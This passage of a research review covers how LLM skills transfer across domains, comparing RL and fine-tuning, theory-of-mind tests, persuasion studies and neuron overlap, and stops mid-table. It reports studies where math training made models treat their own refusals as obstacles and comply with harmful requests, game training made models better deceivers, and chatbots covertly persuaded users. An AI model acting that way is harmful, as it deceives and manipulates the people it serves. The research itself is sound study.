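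Most of these experiments start from a base model, which has been through pretraining but has had little practice at answering questions. A base model may know an answer but fail to put it where the scoring program looks, and almost any further training can fix that. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 10.7% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the model probably learned to give usable answers rather than learning science.

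One remedy is to look at a test that the base model already answers properly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored 83% on school word problems. Reinforcement learning on a different kind of mathematics raised the score to 88%, while after supervised fine-tuning alone the score was 82%.

### The transferability index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had already trained to reason. They sorted the benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (code, science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their transferability index for either of the last two groups is

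index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

Some models' gains transferred to other tasks, while other models got worse at them. Every model trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, and all but one had a positive index for tasks that need little reasoning. Every model trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning. The worst, S1.1-7B, scored −166 on these tasks and −25 on other reasoning tasks.

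These models differed in more than their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
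|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The index for other reasoning was 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for supervised fine-tuning, but both figures come mostly from the planning test, ACPBench. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 on that test for the same base model, so the base model's score of 10.7 here may largely reflect how it gave its answers. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for supervised fine-tuning. The index also becomes very large when a model has learned little mathematics. Another supervised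 copy, which improved least at mathematics, had an index of 742. The scores on individual tests are a better guide, and they show the clearest advantage for reinforcement learning on code and on following instructions.

### Why reinforcement learning often transfers better

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model can already produce, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from another source. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the base model ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The rank differed by an average of 0.98 places after reinforcement learning, compared with 10.6 for one of the models trained with supervised fine-tuning. A method that changes less of the model has fewer chances to damage other skills.

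Later experiments suggest that the comparison was partly unfair to supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer after training on 20,000 worked solutions once. When they trained on the same solutions eight times, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started, so researchers who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't transfer. The final model scored 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, up from 37.5%, and 63.3% on GPQA, up from 44.1%.

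The amount of data matters too. Reinforcement learning lets a model make several attempts at each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning often uses one solution per problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this difference by increasing the supervised data from about 15,000 solutions to 138,000, including many with wrong final answers. Supervised fine-tuning then transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. It did slightly better still when 10% of the solutions came from a stronger model and the rest came from a version of the original model already trained with reinforcement learning.

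So reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised training when developers apply each in the usual way, but the difference isn't inherent to the methods. Hou and colleagues' best supervised data came mostly from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

### Which skills gain from which

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers used reinforcement learning on copies of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, training each copy on 3,000 examples from a single domain.

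Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on those domains themselves. Surprisingly, practice at writing code did little for simulation, which consists of reading code.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with four domains. Their model's mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 points whichever domain it trained on. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but only to 30% after training on mathematics.

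Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Base models have read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training in almost any domain can bring out ability they already have. They have read far fewer logic puzzles of these kinds, so they must learn to solve them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the explanation for mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved both nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat training can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the ability was probably already there.

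This weakens the case for one general ability, because if training on mathematics had improved such an ability, scores on logic puzzles should have risen too. But the skills aren't fully separate either. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) started from a model that already followed instructions, so its gains should depend less on learning the answer format. Training on mathematics raised the model's GPQA score from 57.2% to 61.8%, almost as much as training on science did (62.2%). It raised scores on two coding tests by one point or less.

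Transfer between domains also depends on the difficulty of the tests and the training problems. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiments, training on other domains raised scores on easy coding tests much more than on hard ones. Training only on harder mathematics problems, instead of a mixture, raised the score on contest mathematics from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on a simple coding test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

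Later training can undo earlier gains. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. When they used the same problems in the opposite order, it scored 78% on mathematics and 25% on science. Changing the order therefore changed the science score by 16 points, which is more than many of the transfer effects in this literature.

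### The same training with opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
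|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (code) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, which may explain some of Qwen's gains. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. But neither point explains why Gemma improved at using tools while Qwen got worse.

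Cheng, Huang and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. To check this, they collected 32 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, 16 before training and 16 after, and had another language model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, Qwen used three methods before training, and afterwards used one of them, binary search, all 16 times.

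About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies are not necessarily new, because a model that uses a method in one answer out of ten has about a 19% chance of not using it in any of 16 answers.

Results with many more attempts support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME contest, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained one solved 25. That difference could easily be chance, but training clearly did more to make good answers frequent than to help the model solve new problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Reweighting can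 also produce this result, if training makes a very rare but useful strategy more common.

### A condition for transfer and forgetting

In the theory, the model answers a problem by picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Training favours the strategies that solved the training problems, and this preference carries over to a new task to the extent that the model represents the task and those problems similarly. If cᵢ is the overlap between the new task and training problem i, the support for a strategy is the sum of cᵢ over the training problems that strategy can solve.

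Let S be the set of strategies with the most support, V the set of strategies that work on the new task, and p the untrained model's probability of using a strategy there. After very long training with almost no penalty for moving away from the original model, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

p(S ∩ V) / p(S)

where S ∩ V means the strategies in both sets. Before training, the chance was p(V). Training helps with the new task if the first number is larger and causes forgetting if it is smaller. If no strategy is in both sets, the chance falls to zero.

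Suppose the new task is to draw up a timetable. A model writes equations 20% of the time, tries cases one by one 30% of the time and answers from memory 50% of the time, but only trying cases works for this task. The training set has one problem that either equations or trying cases can solve, and another that only equations can solve.

In model A, the timetable has an overlap of 1 with the first problem and 0 with the second. Equations and trying cases each have a support of 1, and memory has a support of 0. Training therefore removes memory and keeps the other two in their original proportions. The chance of trying cases rises from 30% to 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

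In model B, the timetable has an overlap of 0.5 with each problem. Equations have a support of 1 and trying cases has only 0.5, so the model uses equations and its chance of success falls from 30% to zero. The two models have the same training problems and initial habits, and differ only in which problems the timetable resembles.

The theory also suggests why supervised fine-tuning is riskier. Reinforcement learning supports every strategy that solves a training problem, while supervised fine-tuning supports only those the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher had used equations for both problems, trying cases would have disappeared from model A too. Hou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their larger sets of solutions covered more of the rarer methods. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a Qwen model made Gemma worse on all 14 outside benchmarks but made Qwen worse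 on only ten, which also fits, because a teacher from the same family probably uses strategies closer to the student's own.

The account is plausible, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps and use them to predict which benchmarks would rise or fall. They also assume that the model's way of representing tasks stays fixed during training, and that the library of strategies is fixed. The second assumption rules out new strategies, so the theory can't show that reinforcement learning never creates them.

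### Habits that spread without knowledge

If strategies transfer, a model could become better at many subjects without learning any new facts about them. Checking an answer, for example, is useful in algebra, programming and chemistry. Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The game requires almost no knowledge, but the worked solutions contained plenty of trial and error, backtracking and checking.

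Supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 of these solutions raised Qwen3-14B's score from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench. Both gains were larger than those from training on real mathematics problems whose solutions left out the trial and error. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved much less in mathematics after training on the same game, perhaps because good reasoning habits help only a model with enough knowledge to use them.

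Mathematics training helps less with factual knowledge. It raised the medical exam score by under three points in Huan and colleagues' study, and raised Qwen's by about one point in Cheng, Huang and colleagues'. A model that has learned to check its work still needs medical facts, such as which drugs are dangerous in pregnancy.

Habits may matter in longer tasks too. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied models that work by typing commands into a computer. They distinguished skills, such as running a particular program correctly, from habits, such as inspecting the files first or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. The habits visible in an attempt predicted success with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while individual skills scored about 0.55. This is only a correlation, and an easier task may leave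 more room for good habits. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models that practised using a teacher's feedback on mathematics also got better at using feedback on code.

These results support the view that separate skills share general parts, such as checking and planning. They also show how training in mathematics could affect non-numerical skills, including unwanted ones. Ren and colleagues found that training on long worked solutions in mathematics made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained model wrote excuses for answering, such as "for educational purposes", in 67% of its responses, up from 6% before training. They suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. This is a change in propensity, but it spread in the same way as the useful habits.

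### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters and trained them on one domain at a time. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers train them on many domains. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes two common methods: mixing the domains in one run, or training separate copies of the model and merging them. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes one run that used tens of thousands of simulated environments from more than 20 domains.

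Larger models probably transfer more of what they learn to other domains. When Ren and colleagues gave four Qwen models the same mathematics training, the one with 14 billion parameters improved in most domains, while the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse. Varied training may help too. The LongCat model also did well in randomly generated environments, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training on each one alone, or better. Interference between domains may therefore be a smaller problem for frontier models than the single-domain experiments suggest.

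On the other hand, small base models have more to gain from initial training in reasoning than frontier models have from further training. For example, if a model checks 20% of its answers, training can raise that rate by up to 80 percentage points, but by only five if the model already checks 95%. The large gains in these experiments may come mostly from habits that every frontier model already has, so further training may transfer less.

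Even within a single model, transfer is harder to forecast than progress in the training domain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and extended them to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. These percentages may not hold for a model a hundred times larger. The finding that transfer depends on the base model, the training data and the target task is more likely to hold, because it appeared in several model families.

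Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking without training on security tasks, which suggests that transfer still happens in frontier models, at least between related domains. To measure transfer properly, a developer would have to leave one domain out of training and test how much training on the others improves the model's performance in it. This gets harder as the developer adds domains, because fewer tasks remain that the model has never practised.

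## Whether social and strategic skill come with technical skill

Code, mathematics and science are similar, so transfer among them is weak evidence that a model that improves at proofs also gets better at understanding and persuading people. Reasoning models allow a more direct test. Developers train them, largely on mathematics and code, to reason at length before they answer. Researchers can compare many of them with a similar model that lacks this training, or with the same model when its reasoning is switched off. If technical training also improves social skill, the reasoning version should be better at working out what people think.

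### Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

A typical theory-of-mind test consists of a short story and a question about what a character believes. "Where does Anna think the pumpkin is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the pumpkin is?" is second-order. HiToM has questions up to the fourth order and includes characters who deceive each other. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models, and ToMBench covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

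Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave all three tests to nine models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without reasoning and then with it.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
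| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model scored higher in every pairing on ToMBench, lower in every pairing on ToMATO, and lower in three of the five on HiToM. The DeepSeek pair is the most useful for judging transfer. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and code, yet it scored less than four points higher on ToMBench and scored lower on the other two tests. The Qwen pairs are less useful because they compare the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, so they measure the effect of writing out the reasoning rather than the effect of technical training.

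Gong and colleagues think that long reasoning often harms social understanding. On HiToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. A model can check each step of a mathematical solution before it goes on, but it can't check a guess about someone's motives in the same way. Longer reasoning may therefore only give it more chances to abandon a correct first answer.

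But much of the HiToM result may be due to a limit on answer length. Where the settings allowed it, Gong and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters in length, which is roughly how much English fits into that limit, so the model may often have run out of space before it could answer. When they cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. The model could have been overthinking before, or running out of space; either would explain the rise.

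The losses on ToMATO, which range from 0.5 to 5.7 points, are harder to dismiss because very long wrong answers were less common there. Technical training doesn't seem to have damaged social understanding much, but it also hasn't produced gains close to those in mathematics.

### Familiar stories with a change

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They altered well-known tests so that a model could not rely on having seen them before. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label saying "nike shoes" and then reads it. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, although Jake had packed the box himself. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself.

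Claude earned 71% of the available points on 14 altered questions with reasoning on and 50% with reasoning off. It answered every question correctly in both settings on the standard versions of the best-known false-belief test. Fourteen questions is a very small sample, and every model did badly on four of them, in which the character could have seen an object just by looking.

De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes a model find the right answer more reliably but does not give it a new kind of social ability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues similarly attributed gains in mathematics to a change in how often a model uses strategies it already has.

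A fairly small improvement in social understanding can look like a big one on tests that require a model to get several answers right at once. FANToM, a test based on conversations, can be scored so that a set of questions counts as correct only if the model answers every question correctly. In results that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier research, GPT-4o got 11% of the sets right and the reasoning model o1-preview got 44%. If each set had five independent questions, increasing accuracy per question from 80% to 90% would raise the share of perfect sets from 33% to 59%.

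Another test in the same collection shows how reasoning can improve some answers and worsen others. GPT-4o answered correctly for 38.5% of the characters who were mistaken, and o1-preview for all of them. For characters who weren't mistaken, GPT-4o scored 80.5% and o1-preview scored 36%. o1-preview seems to have treated the questions as tricks and answered as if nearly every character held a false belief. A test with only mistaken characters would not have revealed this problem.

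The two papers are therefore compatible. Reasoning helps a model keep track of who saw what, especially when a story departs from the usual version, but it can hurt if the model runs out of space or looks for a trick that isn't there. Listing possible answers can also hurt. DeepSeek-R1's HiToM score rose from 55% to 69% when Gong and colleagues removed the list, apparently because the model had been looking for reasons to pick each option instead of working through the story.

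### Training theory of mind directly

Developers could also train a model on social questions instead of mathematics. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning on every combination of three theory-of-mind datasets and tested the resulting models on a fourth dataset, OpenToM.

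Training on HiToM raised the model's HiToM score from 44% to 83%, but its OpenToM score rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%. Training on FANToM raised the model's score on FANToM's yes-or-no questions from 27% to 92%, but when Sarangi and Salam gave it the same kind of conversation and asked it to list which characters knew a fact, it did slightly worse than before the training.

The model's HiToM scores also rose with the order of the question, which is strange because people find it harder to follow what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev believes than what Anna believes. After training on only the first three orders, the model got 73% of first-order questions right, 78% of second-order, 87% of third-order and 94% of fourth-order. Sarangi and Salam suspected that it had learned a quirk in how the dataset's stories were generated.

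In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified a shortcut in HiToM. The answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room, so the model can ignore Ben, Carla and Dev. This rule gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. They checked eight datasets and found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

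Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on datasets that had passed their check. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised its OpenToM score from 46% to 89%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. They also rewrote stories so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On these stories, the score dropped by 8 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning and by 17 for the fine-tuned one, so the first model probably relied more on the details that determined the answer.

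This is better evidence of a real skill, but the skill transferred only weakly to other tests. Training on OpenToM raised the model's score on that test by 43 points, but its score on ToMATO, another test without shortcuts, rose by only about 3 points, from 67.5% to 70.4%. Its score on ExploreToM rose more, from 62% to 71%, but that dataset is one of the four with shortcuts. If understanding people were a single module, one would expect training on one good test of it to help much more with another.

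Zhong and colleagues' results also help explain why reasoning models did badly on ToMATO. When they trained a model on ToMATO itself, it scored about three points higher when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. So reasoning can help with these conversations if the model has been trained to reason about people. The models that Gong and colleagues tested had probably been trained to reason mostly about technical problems.

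### From games to mathematics

Training in social skills might also improve technical ones. In *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), language models played murder mysteries against each other. One character is the killer, and the rest question each other, look for clues and vote on who did it. After 100 games, the researchers labelled everything each side had said and done as good if that side won and bad if it lost, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels.

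The games contained no mathematics lessons, but the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 37.4% to 42.6%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 55.4% to 59.4%. Its ability to follow detailed instructions improved by one to three points, while its factual knowledge hardly changed. Games with a fictional world and clues revealed in stages helped more than simpler games.

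Cai and colleagues attribute the gains to the planning and reasoning that the games require. This is possible, since checking an alibi for contradictions is somewhat like checking a proof. But a gain of 5.2 points on MATH-500 is only 26 problems, and the starting scores look low for this model, so the model may partly have learned to present its answers better. Mathematics scores also tend to rise after almost any training, even on ordinary chat requests, so a rise after training on murder mysteries doesn't show that mathematics and social reasoning have much in common.

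In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can process images, on two games that involve no conversation. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a grid and die if they hit a wall or a snake. In Rotation, the model has to say whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

| Type of test | Before | After both games |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
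| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about pictured objects | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Rewarding random moves in Snake instead of good ones left the average score almost the same as before training, so the gains can't come only from learning an answer format. Supervised fine-tuning on Snake lowered the mathematics score to 38.0. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This difference fits better with the view that skills share specific parts than with the view that training strengthens one general ability.

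However, the instructions for Snake included mathematical hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with these hints but by only 0.3 without them, so some of the gain came from the mathematics in the instructions.

### Sounding strategic and winning

Strategic skill is harder to test than theory of mind, because a good plan depends on what the opponent does. To measure it, Cai and colleagues recorded who won and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade how well the players reasoned, communicated and cooperated.

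Interaction grades and win rates often moved in opposite directions. In the simpler games, trained villagers facing an untrained killer averaged 60.5 for interaction, compared with 50.2 for untrained villagers, but they caught the killer in 26% of games, down from 41%. In the more complex games, their grade rose from 53.5 to 56.7 while their win rate fell from 58% to 43%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained villagers again won less often in both kinds of game.

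Cai and colleagues argue that villagers won less often because training had made the killers much better at deception. That can't explain the results of these games, in which the killers were untrained. The villagers had apparently learned to talk like good detectives without getting better at catching killers. A grader that reads a transcript may reward moves that sound strategic, such as confiding a secret to win someone's trust, whether or not they work.

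Trained killers, by contrast, won more often against untrained villagers in three of the four comparisons. Qwen's win rate as the killer rose from 42% to 53% in complex games, and Llama's rose from zero to 49%. The same training therefore seems to have made the models better at deceiving but not at detecting deception. Cai and colleagues suggest that the original models were reluctant to deceive because of their safety training. If so, part of the killers' improvement came from a greater willingness to deceive, and the models may already have had the ability.

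Win rates measure competence better than grades do, but a win rate applies only to the game played. After training, Xie and colleagues' small model won eight of ten games of Snake against Gemini 2.5 Pro and six of ten against o4-mini, both of which are much stronger at mathematics. Ten games are too few to rank the models reliably, but the small model was at least competitive because it had practised. Snake also requires little insight into an opponent's goals, since both players are obviously trying to get the apples.

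Researchers could test whether strategic skill comes with technical skill by having many models bargain with each other over real or simulated money and comparing their profits with their scores in mathematics and code. They would need to vary the opponents, because a model can win by exploiting one opponent's habits. They would also need to include models of similar size with different training, because otherwise a correlation might reflect only the developers' budgets.

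### Persuading real people

Persuasion is easier to measure directly, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

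| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned more if they persuaded more people. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Donations measure persuasion especially well, because people can't make one just to please a researcher who asks for their opinion.

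Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write, which weakens the case that persuasion arrived along with its other skills. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar limits, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI may therefore persuade people mostly by knowing many relevant facts and producing them quickly, which depends more on general knowledge than on understanding the person it is talking to.

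How much an AI persuades people also depends on the setting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' opinions on universal basic income. Over eight weeks, it shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly had about ten times the effect, enough to move that person to about the 63rd percentile.

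Open conversations worked well in the same experiment, so the weak covert effect doesn't mean that the AI was bad at persuasion. A covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and can't devote a whole conversation to it. So a model's score for open debate could greatly overstate how well it manipulates people who don't know it is trying to. The score could also understate this ability, because neither experiment tested whether a model can persuade one particular engineer to hand over a password.

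### Bigger models and persuasion training

If persuasion depended mostly on general ability, models should become much more persuasive as they get bigger and better at everything else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 models and almost 77,000 people. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Among models the researchers had trained identically for conversation, it added 1.8 points.

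The trend disappeared among models that companies had trained in their own ways. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for Grok 3, which probably used about twelve times as much computing power. An earlier GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, shifted them by 8.6. Later training therefore added about three points, as much as the trend predicts from a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power.

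The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o, whose pretraining had used about 50 times as much computing power. Fine-tuning the persuading model on successful conversations made no clear difference.

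The method that worked did not change the persuader's weights. The small model could already write more persuasive replies but could not identify them. Tested alone, it would have seemed a weak persuader, but anyone with enough conversation data could have made it a strong one without improving its mathematics or code.

The models again persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, although the changes that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This kind of persuasion draws on the knowledge that every large model acquires in pretraining, so it improves partly with general progress. But a model's persuasiveness also depends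 heavily on later training, and a high score in mathematics or hacking is a poor predictor of it.

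## Whether different skills use different parts of the network

Reasoning models gained much less in theory of mind than in mathematics, but this doesn't show that the two skills depend on different neurons. A model could use many of the same neurons for both and still improve at only one. Researchers can test for shared neurons by finding the ones that matter most for each skill and disabling them. Han and colleagues did this in six models and concluded that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning each depend on a largely separate set of neurons. Other researchers have used different methods and found much less separation.

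### How attribution patching works

The obvious way to find the neurons that a task needs is to disable them one at a time. But the smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million neurons and most of the tasks have around 1,000 problems, so this would take more than a billion runs for a single task. Han and colleagues used a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

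1. Write two versions of a problem that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly.
4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activations by its gradient.

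The result is the neuron's score:

score = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient

Three invented neurons show what the score picks out.

| Neuron | Activation for 86 + 15 | Activation for 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Neuron A responds differently to the two sums and influences the answer, so it gets a high score. Neuron B responds differently but has almost no influence. Neuron C has the most influence of the three, but it scores zero because its activation is the same for both sums.

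For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. The scores are estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and the real difference between two activations may be large.

### Overlap between tasks

The 46 tasks came from four domains:

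- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after "The actresses".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covered arithmetic, logic, and predicting what a short Python program returns.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck or an iron chain will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition, or whether someone who gives Wei orders is Wei's boss.

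Han and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. They also dropped a task for any model that did this on fewer than 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%).

They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means the lists share 229 neurons (229/1,771), and 3.0% means they share 58 (58/1,942).

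Even two arithmetic tasks may have mostly different lists of most important neurons. But two lists of 1,000 neurons picked at random from a million would share only about one. Tasks in different domains therefore share few of their most important neurons, though many more than expected by chance.

A computer used only these overlaps to sort the tasks into four groups, which came close to matching the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Mathematics shared many more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. This fits the evidence that training in one technical skill often improves another, although training on mathematics did little for code in some experiments.

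### Replacing the neurons' activations

A high score only suggests that a neuron matters, so Han and colleagues also ran ablations. They chose neurons using one task and tested the model on another. For example, while the model worked on 86 + 15, they took neurons chosen using a coding task and replaced their activations with the ones they would have had for 86 + 16. If those neurons carry information that addition needs, the model should tend to answer 102.

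Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. The table shows the losses for each domain.

| Domain | Loss on its tasks from its own neurons | Loss on its tasks from other domains' neurons | Loss its neurons caused in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
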